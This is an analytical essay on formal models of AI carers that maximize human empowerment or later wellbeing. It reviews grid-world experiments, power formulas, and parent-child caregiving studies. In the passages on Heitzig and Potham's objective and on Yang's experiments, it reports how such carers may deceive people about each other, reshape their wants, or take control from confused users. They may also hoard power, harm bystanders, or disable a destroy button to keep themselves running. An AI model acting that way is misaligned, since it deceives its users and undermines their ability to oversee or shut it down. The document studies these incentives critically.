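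Zhao and Cannell's most useful disagreement was about the hovering spacecraft. Cannell blamed the settings, since the copilot did help when the bonus was small, and said that in a longer game with limited fuel, the best way to preserve the pilot's options would be to land safely. Zhao replied that human empowerment is "not a safe target for optimization" if too much of it does harm. A carer with a short time horizon ignores the person's later options, while one with a long horizon never lets them spend their money. A fixed deadline would help somewhat. If the carer maximized only Anna's power on her next birthday, it would have no reason to restrict how she used it the day after, but it would still have a reason to get her to save until then.

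Cannell says that the word "almost" in his title covers these cases. He would use empowerment for the long term and a learned model of people's wants for the short term, such as when someone wants an expensive meal alone. He also thinks that much apparent spending is really exchange, since a submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. I think the learned model is a large concession, because a carer that has to learn what Anna wants for dinner faces the problems of assistance games again. JenniferRM made the simpler proposal that the AI ask people whether they want a particular kind of power before giving it to them, though the empowerment formula doesn't reward asking.

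Neither side has a proof about superhuman AI. The convergence claim is a sketch, and Steiner's ocean is a metaphor.

### What happens to the neighbours

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, by Claire Yang and colleagues, examines how assistance affects a *bystander*, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant doesn't serve. For instance, an assistant that books scarce meeting rooms for a manager can leave the rest of the team with nowhere to meet.

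Under this definition, the trained assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode is lower with it than with a reference assistant. Later steps count for slightly less in the total. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

Suppose Anna's neighbour Bert chooses equally often between four moves. With the random assistant, the moves take him to four different places, so an observer who sees where he ends up learns 2 bits about his choice. The trained assistant has put boxes in the way, and three of the moves now leave him where he is. The observer can learn only whether he made the fourth move, or 0.81 bits, so the trained assistant has reduced the measure by 1.19 bits at that step. The measure can fall even if Bert still gets everywhere he used to, for example because somebody else now carries him there.

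Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when this happens. An assistant's action counts as a trade-off here if it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's, compared with the reference assistant. The bystander loses overall if the trained assistant chooses trade-offs often enough that his total loss from them exceeds whatever he gains from its other effects. If it makes ten more trade-offs than the reference assistant and each lowers Bert's empowerment by at least 0.3 bits, he loses overall unless he gains back at least 3 bits elsewhere. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it shows that the assistant can disempower Bert without any ill will towards him, or even any knowledge of what he wants.

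To test how often this happens, the researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds. A user and a bystander each walk to their own goals, which reappear elsewhere once reached. Walls and movable boxes block the way. The assistant learns either to increase the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal, although the paper's appendix says that the goal-helping assistant can observe the user's goal. Neither assistant gets a reward for the bystander's empowerment.

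The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
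| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. The layouts are the same for both, so the difference comes from what the assistants learned to do.

### Why one assistant froze the bystander

When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander, it disempowered him in nearly every layout. In the runs that Yang and colleagues examined closely, it froze him whenever he tried to move near the user. They suggest that it treats his movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and freezing him removes that noise. The empowering assistant estimates the user's empowerment by simulating futures in which the bystander moves at random. They argue that it has less reason to stop him because its simulations already include his movement.

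This hypothesis may not be the whole explanation. A bystander who moves at random can still block the user, so freezing him could sometimes raise the user's estimated empowerment too. The 27% and 96% are also shares of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, whether or not the assistant froze him. If the random reference assistant sometimes freezes him as well, his baseline is lower in the last row, which makes a loss harder to detect. That would affect both columns, so it can't explain the gap between them.

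Giving the empowering assistant more ability sometimes reduced harm. It disempowered the bystander in 56% of layouts when it could move only nearby boxes, but in 31% when it could move any box. The researchers suspect that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to choose one that hurts somebody else. The assistant that could move any box also had no body taking up space. The further fall to 27% could be due to chance, as could the goal-inferring assistant's change from 61% to 58%.

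The worst layouts show how an assistant can do harm by accident. In one, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. It did this only when its objective was to increase the user's empowerment, perhaps because an assistant working towards a goal would have had a reason to move elsewhere. In another, the assistant arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and waited in it until the user came that way. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and an assistant without a body could have moved the box from anywhere but left it in place. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so freeing the bystander earned the assistant no reward.

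### Counting the bystander too

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which Yang and colleagues call *joint empowerment*. They tried it in 110 further layouts, in which each person had to pick up a key before entering a goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Rewarding joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%.

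Across the 106 layouts, joint empowerment significantly lowered the user's reward and raised the bystander's. Some people would accept that as fair, but a buyer might not want an assistant that serves the neighbours equally. The researchers gave both people the same weight and acknowledge that nothing in the theory determines the right one. With equal weights, an action that gives Anna 1.5 bits and takes 0.1 bits from each of twenty neighbours lowers total empowerment by 0.5 bits, so the assistant wouldn't take it. The assistant would also have to know what each neighbour is able to do, which is hard for a machine that meets strangers in a corridor.

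All of these worlds are 5-by-5 grids, where three characters and a few boxes are bound to get in each other's way, so the rates are weak evidence of how often bystanders would lose out in a house or an office. The measure covers only the next three steps, exactly as long as a freeze lasts, so it is well suited to detecting a freeze but not a slow loss of influence over months. It is also estimated as if everyone moved at random, whereas the formal definition uses their actual behaviour.

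The user and the bystander were route-planning programs that took the shortest path to their goals and never adapted to the assistant. A real bystander would complain to the user, who might tell the assistant to let him through.

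## Can a measure of attainable goals repair empowerment?

Channel capacity counts every outcome Anna could in principle bring about, even if she could never work out how. One possible repair is to consider all the goals she might have and count those she could achieve, given how she really behaves. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) builds an objective for machines on this idea. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham derived much of this objective from axioms, meaning conditions that any acceptable formula must meet.

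The carer needs a list of goals Anna might have and a human model that predicts how she would act if she had each of them, but it doesn't try to find out what she wants. It uses the list and the model to calculate her chance of attaining each goal, then her power, then everyone's power, and then everyone's power over time.

### From one goal to one person

A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which Anna is holding a glass of sherry. Her capability C for a goal is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the episode has ended without it. Otherwise,

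C = γₕ × (the average of C over the states that may come next).

The discount γₕ is slightly below 1, so C is Anna's chance of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. The average assumes that she acts as the human model predicts for someone with that goal, and that the carer follows its own policy. If γₕ is 0.99 and a one-step trip to the kitchen succeeds 90% of the time, C is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. If she can keep trying until she succeeds, C rises to 0.989.

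A measure of attainable goals correctly handles the box that encrypts Anna's button presses. She has only about a one-in-a-million chance of getting any particular outcome she wants from the box, so it adds practically nothing to her power under this measure.

*Goal-attainment power* combines her capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …).

The exponent ζ sets how much reliability matters, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Every state must satisfy at least one goal on the list, so the sum always includes a 1 for the present state. If Anna can also attain two other goals with certainty, and we ignore delay, she has log₂(1 + 1 + 1), or about 1.58 bits. If each of those two goals depends on a coin toss, each adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the sum, so she has log₂(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.58 bits, and would need eight such goals to match two certain ones.

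Because the list covers whatever she might want, the carer gains nothing by persuading her to like tea. It also no longer has the reason to disrupt her habits that it had under effective empowerment. Her four doors give her log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and locking any one of them, including the garden door, lowers that to 2.

### From one person to everyone, over time

A carer that counts only Anna's power may reduce her neighbour Bert's, so the objective combines the power of everyone the carer affects:

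P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …).

Each person adds a penalty that shrinks as their power grows. With ξ = 1, the penalty is 1 for someone with 0 bits, 1/2 for someone with 1 bit and 1/4 for someone with 2 bits. Two people with 2 bits each score −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other 0, they score −log₂(1/16 + 1), or about −0.09. Adding their bits would give 4 in both cases.

If Anna and Bert each have 1 bit of power, no increase in Bert's power can make up for taking away Anna's. This protection weakens as more people stand to gain. With ξ = 1, raising two neighbours from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each outweighs Anna's loss. For the loss of Anna's 1 bit to outweigh any gain to a million neighbours, a designer would need to set ξ to about 20.

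The formula can also give a larger population a lower score. One person with 2 bits scores 2, but two such people together score only 1, so a machine that could influence how many people exist would have a reason to prefer fewer. This problem doesn't arise in the formal model because the list of people is fixed in advance. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings.

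The next step adds up the penalties over time, with later ones counting for a little less, and averages over the possible futures:

L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + γᵣ2^(−ηP₁) + γᵣ²2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ].

Here P₀ is everyone's combined power now, P₁ is their power one step later, and E means the average. A positive η favours spreading power evenly over time. With η = 1 and no discounting, two days at P = 2 give a total penalty of 0.5, while a day at 0 followed by a day at 4 gives 1.06. More power tomorrow therefore can't easily make up for leaving people powerless today. A positive ρ makes the carer averse to uncertainty.

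Finally, the carer maximizes this score only softly, choosing each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-term score in bits. With β = 5, an action that scores one bit more than the alternative is 32 times as likely, so the carer still takes the worse one about 3% of the time. The maximization is soft because the formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a strict maximizer might push those to terrible extremes. But this means the carer will sometimes do things that are harmful even by its own score.

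| Layer | What the axioms establish | What the designers chose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attaining a goal | C depends on some kind of average over next states | The plain average, times a discount |
| One person's power | The logarithm of a sum of powers, with ζ above 1 | ζ = 2 |
| Power across people | The formula for P, with ξ above 0 | The size of ξ |
| Power over time | Three possible forms | The form that favours an even spread (η above 0) |
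| Uncertain futures | Three possible forms | The form that dislikes uncertainty (ρ above 0), with ρ = 1 for easy calculation |
| The carer's policy | Better actions should be more likely | The soft rule with 2^(βQ) |

The axioms contain value judgements. One requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave P unchanged, which someone who cares about total power could reject. The main argument for ζ = 2 relies on a symmetry in which, with k possible outcomes, full control would score log₂ k bits and pure chance would score −log₂ k. But the framework requires the present state to be included among the goals, and pure chance then cannot score below zero, which weakens the argument.

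### Menus, orders and buttons

Heitzig and Potham work out what the objective implies in several toy situations. One is the panel of buttons, where Anna is 20 times as likely to press the button she wants as any one of the others. If we count only the outcomes of the buttons, four buttons give her 1.60 bits, 19 give her 2.40 and 100 give her 1.50, so the carer gives her about 19.

This is an improvement, but with 19 buttons Anna presses the right one only 20/38 = 53% of the time. Other ratios give much the same result, because when ζ = 2 the best menu is usually one where the person is right about half the time. A designer would have to raise ζ to about 10 to get menus where she is right nine times out of ten.

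The objective also gives the carer a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose Anna again names the wrong box of letters 10% of the time, and γₕ is 0.99. If the carer acts on her first order, her capability for each choice is 0.891. If it waits for two matching orders, her capability is 0.964. Requiring three lowers it to 0.958 because of the delay, so the carer asks her to confirm only once.

That calculation assumes the carer counts only the person's present power. If the carer also counts her later power, it gains by asking her more often than her mistakes justify, because she keeps the choice until somebody acts on it.

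Commitments help because people can plan better when they know how the carer will respond. In an example from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, the carer can do either of two tasks, and Anna may want either. The present state doesn't count as a goal here. If the carer picks a task itself, Anna attains one goal for certain, and her power is 0 bits. If it waits for her to press one of two unlabelled buttons, she has to guess, and her power is log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, and she presses the right one 90% of the time, her power is log₂(0.81 + 0.81), or about 0.70 bits, so the carer chooses this option.

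The binding commitment matters because, once Anna has pressed a button, either task would leave her with the same power. Without it, the objective would give the carer no reason to do the task she asked for.

The carer in this example also has an incentive to take control. If Anna pressed the right button less than about 71% of the time, two unreliable goals would be worth less than one certain goal, and the carer would score higher by choosing for her. This would most affect people who are easily confused, who are also the most likely to need a carer. Raising ζ to shorten menus makes the problem worse. With ζ = 10, the carer would choose for anyone who pressed the right button less than 93% of the time.

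Dangerous options count for much less than they do under channel capacity. One example in the 2025 version is a pill that would put Anna into a permanent coma. If she can attain about 100 goals without the pill, the carer lets her have it only if her chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million. But the same reasoning applies to a ladder that lets her do one more thing and carries a tiny risk of disabling her completely. The carer would take the ladder away even if Anna thought the risk was worth taking, which is paternalistic.

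In the off-switch game, a machine's deference depends on its uncertainty about what the person wants, whereas here it depends on how much power she would lose without the machine. Suppose Anna can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the carer's help and 90 without it, and that a working pause button gives her one more. With ξ and η both at 1, the carer leaves the button on if it expects her to press it on fewer than about one step in eleven. A button that destroys the carer would end its help permanently, so the carer leaves that button on only if it expects her to press it on fewer than roughly one step in a thousand. In most cases, the carer lets Anna pause it but prevents her from destroying it.

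### What the carer could still gain by doing

The carer tolerates less pausing as Anna becomes more dependent. If she could attain only 20 goals without help, instead of 90, the carer would disable the pause button if it expected her to press it more than about once in 380 steps. Enfeeblement therefore still gives the carer a reason to keep itself running.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the carer assume that it may break down. For example, one way of helping Anna might let her attain 100 goals while the carer works and 20 when it doesn't, while another lets her attain 90 and 60. A carer that expects to work forever picks the first, which makes her more dependent on it, but one that assumes it will be out of action more than about 3% of the time picks the second. The designer can also make the carer assume that it may become corrupted and start to minimize people's power, which gives it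 a reason not to make itself too powerful.

Without such a correction, the carer may gain more power than it gives. In one of the 2025 examples, it opens boxes of switches, each of which controls some aspect of the world. Suppose each box holds ten switches, and Anna can read the labels on four of them, while only the carer can read the other six. The carer gives her the four and keeps the six, since handing over switches she can't use would delay the next box. After five boxes, she has 20 switches and the carer has 30. The carer uses its switches only when that helps it open more boxes. Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people's power also grows. It would clearly be a problem if the carer's objective turned out to be wrong.

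The carer may also mislead people about each other. Suppose Anna and Bert each want to decide how the afternoon goes, and each can insist or give way. If both insist, each succeeds with probability 1/6. If only one insists, that person is certain to succeed and the other succeeds with probability 1/3. If both give way, each succeeds with probability 3/4. When they predict each other correctly, one insists and the other gives way. But if the carer leads each to believe that the other will insist, both give way.

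With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the deception reduces their combined penalty from 10 to about 3.6. This creates an incentive to manipulate people, even though the deception makes the outcome more equal. Heitzig and Potham propose an extra penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the human model predicts. They also say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they raise people's total power. This defence is weak because it relies on the same measure of power that is being evaluated.

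Two faults of channel capacity survive in a milder form. One is the incentive to save options. Suppose Anna's ticket is good for one of four outings this week, and she needs the carer to drive her. On Monday the carer commits to a day. If the carer doesn't discount, η and ξ are 1, and γₕ is 0.99, the week's penalties total 6.2 for going on Monday, 1.5 for going on Sunday and 7 for never going. The carer therefore still makes her wait until Sunday, but it no longer gains by keeping her at home forever, because an outing that will never happen isn't attainable.

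The other is the panel of coloured lamps. If the list of goals includes every colour, eight lamps give Anna log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, while putting sherry and water within reach gives her only 1.58, so the carer still installs the lamps. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the measure if it divides some kinds of goal more finely than others. Their alternative treats every possible state as a goal, which removes the separate list but makes the result depend on how finely the carer's model divides the world.

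These calculations also depend on the human model. If Anna is only five times as likely to press the right button as any other, but the carer believes that the ratio is 20, it will still give her 19 buttons. She will then press the right one 22% of the time, compared with 63% if it had given her four. An assistance game also needs a human model, but the model used here has to predict what Anna would do with goals she has never had, so no one can fully check it by watching her. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient model that overstates what people can do. A carer with such a model would wrongly believe that it was empowering them.

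### One robot, one door

The August 2026 paper contains no experiments, which are planned for a companion paper. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version reports a small experiment in a grid world. A locked door stood between a simulated person and the square she wanted to reach, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot didn't know her goal and treated every open square as a possible goal.

The agent first learned how the human would move towards each possible goal, and then learned its own policy from her power to attain goals. In all five training runs, it picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

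The experiment shows that the objective can produce useful help without any information about the person's actual goal. But Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers had already learned, using simpler measures of choice, to open doors for a leader, and this experiment didn't compare its objective with any other. It included only one person, so it couldn't test how the formula divides power between people. It also couldn't test deception, menus or the pause button, and the robot's model of the human came from the same simulation as the person.

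*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes Heitzig and Potham's measure as the closest to its own, but defines power more strictly, as what a person could still secure whatever an adviser told them. By that standard, someone who comes to rely on a carer has lost power even if the carer is kind. Goal-attainment power, by contrast, counts in full whatever Anna can achieve with the carer's help, because it assumes that the carer will keep following its present policy.

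### Adding beliefs about what she wants

Ignoring Anna's actual goals protects her from some kinds of manipulation, but it is also why she ends up with lamps. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise with assistance games. The carer starts with equal weights on all the goals and changes them as it learns about her, so her power becomes

I = log₂(w₁C₁^ζ + w₂C₂^ζ + …),

where the weights w add up to 1 and represent how likely she is to have each goal.

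Suppose the list contains sherry, water and the eight lamp colours. With equal weights, the sum inside the logarithm is 0.2 if the carer puts the drinks within reach and 0.8 if it installs the lamps. After watching her for a while, the carer puts a weight of 0.6 on sherry, 0.3 on water and 0.1 on all the colours together. The sum is now 0.9 for the drinks and 0.1 for the lamps, so the carer puts the drinks within reach.

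As the weights concentrate on one goal, the carer turns into an ordinary assistant, and its incentive to control grows. Suppose Anna can choose between three drinks and gets the one she wants 90% of the time. Leaving the choice to her scores 0.9² = 0.81 whatever the weights are. If the carer instead fetches sherry and succeeds 99% of the time, the score is 0.99² ≈ 0.98 times the weight on sherry. The carer therefore leaves the choice to Anna until it is about 83% sure that she wants sherry, and then takes over.

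The designer can prevent this by making the carer gradually forget what it has learned, so that it never becomes that sure. A carer that learns fast and forgets slowly is close to an assistant, while one that learns slowly and forgets fast stays close to a purely empowering agent. Forgetting also makes sense if Anna's wants change.

But if the carer learns the weights from Anna's wants, it can again have an incentive to change those wants. Suppose sherry is available half the time and tea always is, and the carer gives sherry a weight of 0.6 and tea 0.4. The sum is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55. If the carer persuades Anna to prefer tea and the weights move to 0.1 and 0.9, the sum rises to 0.925. With fixed equal weights, it would stay at 0.625. A designer who lets the weights follow Anna's changing wants therefore has to choose between her old wants and her new ones, which is the choice Carroll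 and colleagues describe.

Heitzig and Potham also mention a way to combine the two approaches while keeping them separate. An assistance game would determine how to help Anna, but the carer could take only actions that it didn't expect to reduce everyone's long-term power below its present level. That limit could weight all goals equally, so persuading her to like tea wouldn't loosen it. Within the limit, the carer would still have the assistance game's incentives, and in some situations no action might satisfy the limit.

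## What do models of parents and children add?

Goal-attainment power counts everything Anna can achieve while the carer is there to help. Parents usually also want their child to manage without them. A child who can do things only with her father's help is not ready to leave home. In *Computational Principles of Caregiving*, the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner (2024) formalizes this idea by proposing that caring actions maximize the cared-for person's utility at a later point, when that person has to act alone.

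### Scoring the carer after it has gone

In his talk at the 2025 symposium of Gopnik and colleagues, Kleiman-Weiner gives the proposal the form of an MDP with two periods. In the developmental period, carer and learner act together. In the autonomous period, the carer is gone and the learner makes every choice. If the carer leaves after step T, and U is the learner's utility at each step, the carer picks the policy with the highest expected value of

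U(T+1) + U(T+2) + … + U(T+N).

The sum excludes steps 1 to T, so events in those steps matter only through what the learner carries forward, such as skills, beliefs and good health.

Suppose Anna's great-granddaughter Mia, who is five, wants her father to tie her shoes. He will be there for 10 more mornings, and then she will have 100 mornings alone. A morning with tied shoes is worth 1. She can tie them herself 20% of the time, and each attempt with her father watching raises that rate by 5 percentage points. Without him she stops improving.

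| | Father ties the shoes | Mia practises |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 mornings | 10 | 4.25 |
| Next 100 mornings, alone | 20 | 70 |

A father who grants her present wish goes by the first row and ties her shoes, whereas the two-period carer goes only by the second row and lets her practise tying them.

A patient welfare maximizer would also let her practise, because the total over all 110 mornings is 74.25 with practice and 30 without it. But if the father stayed for all 110 mornings, he could score 110 by tying her shoes every time, and any practice would lower that total. So patience alone doesn't make a carer teach, and in this example the carer teaches because it is going to leave.

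The same sum can be higher when a parent allows some danger. Say Mia's later life is worth 100 and a lasting injury would take 40 off it. If she never climbs anything, she has a 5% chance of such an injury once she is alone, because she can't judge heights. Climbing under supervision cuts that to 1%, but adds a 0.1% chance of the injury now. Keeping her on the ground scores 100 − 0.05 × 40 = 98, and letting her climb scores about 100 − 0.011 × 40 = 99.56. Her father therefore lets her climb and accepts the bruises. He would forbid it if the risk of lasting injury during practice were above roughly 4%.

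This gives the carer a reason to refuse that an assistance game lacks. The carer can accept that a toddler really wants to eat the biscuit or put a fork in the socket, and still say no because of the later consequences.

To compute the best policy, the carer would have to forecast the effects of each lesson over years. Kleiman-Weiner calls this problem generally intractable and suggests approximations from machine learning: ordering tasks by difficulty, exploring safely, and maximizing empowerment.

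### Paying now for later

Some help works by changing what the learner knows. In *Preparing a learner for an independent future*, Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) model a learner who plans sensibly given her beliefs, which may be wrong. The carer simulates her planning, predicts what she would do later with different beliefs, and intervenes where the change will be most valuable.

Suppose pointing Mia towards the playground takes one minute and teaching her to read the map takes six. If the map saves her two minutes on each later trip, the lesson has made up its extra five minutes by the third of those trips. The lesson would not save time if the family moved away tomorrow. Participants in Sundar and colleagues' study likewise favoured improving a learner's knowledge over immediate efficiency, but only when the knowledge had future value. Because of this condition, the model does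 not favour teaching in response to every request.

The trade-off also arises between adults and software. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) considers an algorithm that chooses which information a doctor will use. It can keep selecting a throat culture, which she already knows how to interpret, or choose something more accurate that she would have to learn to interpret.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials that come close to the two-period model. In the second trial, 585 American adults solved three easy fraction problems and then 11 mostly harder ones. About half had GPT-5, preloaded with the solutions, in a sidebar for those 11. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems.

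People with the assistant did better while they had it. On the last three problems, after losing it, they solved 71%, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone throughout. The gap was larger in the first trial, 57% against 74%, but that trial's rule for excluding weak participants could have removed more of them from the group without AI. People who had lost the assistant also skipped more problems in the first trial, but the difference in skipping in the second trial could be due to chance.

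Of the people with the assistant, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who hadn't used the assistant solved 89%. The three groups had similar scores at the start, but they chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't prove that hints are safer. The session took only about 15 minutes, so it doesn't show that the loss lasts either. But the results do show that the assistant's best behavior depends on when it is scored, since it should give the answers if scored on the first 11 problems but probably shouldn't if scored on the last three.

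### When should a parent take over?

A parent watching a child struggle with a buckle has to decide every few seconds whether to take over. Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *When Bayesians take over* (2025), model this decision as a POMDP. The hidden part of the state is p, the chance that the child succeeds on any one attempt. The parent's belief about p is a Beta(α, β) distribution, which has a mean of α/(α + β). Beta(1,1) treats every value of p as equally likely, so its mean is one half. Each failure adds 1 to β. A success ends the task, so α never changes while the parent is still deciding.

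Taking over ends the task and earns r_takeover. Waiting costs r_c, and earns r_success if the child then manages alone. With m as the mean of the belief, the value of the situation is

V(β) = max{ −r_c + m × r_success + (1 − m) × V(β + 1), r_takeover }.

The value now depends on the value after one more failure, which depends on the value after another. Shachnai and colleagues solve this by assuming that the parent takes over after some large number of failures and working backwards. If waiting and taking over are equally good, the parent waits.

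Suppose waiting reduces the payoff by 1, taking over is worth 4, and the belief starts at Beta(1,1). The table gives the value of waiting once more when the child's own success is worth 10 and when it is worth 7.

| Failures so far | Expected chance of success | Waiting, success worth 10 | Waiting, success worth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 6.72 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 5.43 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4.65 | 3.75 |
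| 3 | 1/5 | 4.20 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 1/7 | 3.86 | 3.43 |

If success is worth 10, waiting after four failures is worth −1 + 10/6 + (5/6) × 4 = 4, the same as taking over, so the parent waits once more and takes over after the fifth failure. If success is worth 7, the parent takes over after the second. A child who succeeds on one attempt in five would fail the first five attempts 33% of the time and the first two 64% of the time, so lowering the value of success from 10 to 7 roughly doubles the takeovers.

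In the takeover model, the child's own success is worth more than a takeover because it can bring learning and confidence. But the child's skill stays fixed during the task, and a failed attempt teaches nothing. In the shoelace example, each attempt raises Mia's chance of tying her shoes by 5 percentage points on each of 100 later mornings. That adds 5 tied pairs on average, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If failures teach that much, a parent who follows the takeover model steps in too early. The model describes how parents decide, and a designer shouldn't copy it as a standard for good care.

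### Sixty families and some hockey clothes

To test the model, the researchers asked 60 parents at a children's museum to sit with their four- or five-year-old while the child put on hockey clothes. The task had 11 parts, such as fastening a shinguard strap. Twenty other children had already done the task alone, which gave a typical time for each part. Half the parents read that getting dressed builds skills such as problem-solving. The others read that dressing up would deepen the child's experience of the museum.

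Parents took over more on the slower parts and when they rated their child as less capable, and they took over less after reading a note about learning. Leonard and Shachnai report in their project summary, *Over-engaged parenting and science achievement in early childhood*, that presenting tasks as learning opportunities reduced taking over by 50%. The note had a clear effect on parents who rated their child's skill low and hardly any on those who rated it high, though the evidence for that difference was borderline.

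The full model reproduced these patterns, and versions without skill beliefs or task difficulty missed some of them. The fit is weaker evidence because the researchers chose how to turn each rating into a starting belief. In the model, parents who gave the top rating started with the child's true chance of success, and all other parents started with an estimate that was far too low. Parents also gave their ratings after the task, so some who had just done up the straps may have rated the child lower to match.

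Separate evidence suggests that parents really are too pessimistic. Shachnai, Belluck and Leonard, in *Parents underestimate young children's abilities which may undermine their parenting practices*, asked 100 parents how much of various tasks their child could do alone. The estimates averaged about 20 percentage points below what children of that age can do. Parents also expected the hockey clothes to take children 5.5 minutes, but children needed only 2.8. In data described at the symposium, from over 400 families, parents also often misjudged the value of a child's own effort and intervened when they didn't need to.

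In the takeover model, such a mistake can sustain itself. A parent who starts with a Beta(1,6) prior, expecting success one time in seven, takes over at once and never sees the child try. When researchers made 30 parents watch without helping, 40% volunteered afterwards that their child was more competent than they had realized, and 37% said they would allow more independence. A machine carer with a poor model of Anna could likewise fail to correct it, and would need to step back now and then to find out what she can do.

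### Being needed less, and saying no

Christian discusses two stories about machines that care for people badly: E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", in which a machine feeds, houses and doctors everyone, and Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt", in which a boy is appalled that he might have to tie his own shoes. He concludes that real care must enable people to look after one another and to stop needing care. Kleiman-Weiner's objective is close to the second requirement but omits the first, since the learner in the two-period model has nobody to look after.

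Christian expects a carer to refuse some requests from adults as well as children. A machine that infers a compulsive gambler's goals from behaviour and then serves them helps the gambler gamble. Christian considers several possible grounds for refusing. The carer may have wishes of its own, such as not wanting the child electrocuted. It may act for the person's future self, who will be grateful. It may side with the person's higher goals against lower ones, or appeal to what is objectively good for them. Kleiman-Weiner's model relies mainly on the future self. That works well for keeping children away from sockets and sweets, because almost all of them would agree with the refusal as adults.

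Current assistants rarely have to choose between helping and refusing in this sense, but some users ask them to hold back. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that support human agency, including whether they encourage learning. In each of the 500 learning tests, a user, often a student, asks a question and requests guidance without the answer. Another model grades the reply, starting from 10 points and deducting 7 for giving the solution, 5 for a method that leaves nothing to think about, 4 for asking no guiding questions, and at most 4 for each other fault. A clear explanation that ends with the answer and asks nothing therefore scores 0.

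The average was 33.5%. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 62.0%, and GPT-5, the best OpenAI model, scored 42.9%. Typical replies explained the problem step by step and then stated the answer. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores provide little evidence about today's assistants. The judging models also agreed with one another less about learning than about some other behaviours.

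These users had asked not to see the answer, so a low score mostly means that the model didn't follow their instructions. The benchmark doesn't test whether an assistant would protect the skills of someone who just wants the answer, which is the harder case for Kleiman-Weiner's objective. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against maximizing the scores.

Some designers have included the growth of the user's skill in the machine's objective. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) describes shared control for tasks such as driving, in which the machine weighs safety and performance against how much the user can learn from a situation. A student racing driver who corners well on the ideal line may not know how to recover after drifting wide, so the system guides the driver towards positions off the line. This rewards growth directly, but it also steers people into difficulty for their own good.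 Unlike a commuter, a student who signed up for lessons has agreed to this.

### Who decides what she will want?

The two-period sum contains the learner's later utility, which the carer helps to form. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) shows how, using a simulated learner in a small grid. The learner receives a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward and a reward of 0.4 from a carer for reaching a green square. After 6,000 episodes the carer leaves. An ordinary learner soon stops going to the square, because it is still penalized for walking but no longer rewarded for arriving.

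A second learner also trained a network to predict the carer's rewards, and used the predictions as its own reward once the carer had gone. It kept reaching the square as often as if the carer had stayed. When the researchers trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the learner collected internal reward by going round in loops, and reached the square less often. Christian mentions a girl who did something similar with real praise. After being praised for sweeping up crumbs, she tipped them out to sweep them up again.

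If carers can install wants this way, Kleiman-Weiner's objective gives them an incentive to manipulate. Suppose that with the best teaching Mia has a 20% chance of becoming a violinist and a 99% chance of keeping a tidy room. If her carer can teach her to value either one at 1, the carer scores 0.99 by teaching her to love tidiness and 0.2 by teaching her to love the violin. This is the same problem as the persuasion about tea, except that the carer has her whole childhood to influence her. A designer could at least score Anna's carer by the wants Anna started with, but a five-year-old has no settled view about careers, and her parents can't avoid influencing the one she forms.

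Scoring how many different goals Mia could reach alone would remove this particular gain, because the score wouldn't depend on which goals she came to want. That is a reason to prefer her empowerment after the carer leaves to the utility it is meant to approximate, though using empowerment would bring back the problem of the panel of coloured lamps.

Beliefs raise a similar problem. Sundar and colleagues' carer values a change in belief by how useful it is later. If a story about wolves keeps Mia out of the quarry more reliably than the truth about loose rock, the story scores higher. Many parents would tell her that story, but an adult could fairly object on discovering that an assistant had misled them in the same way.

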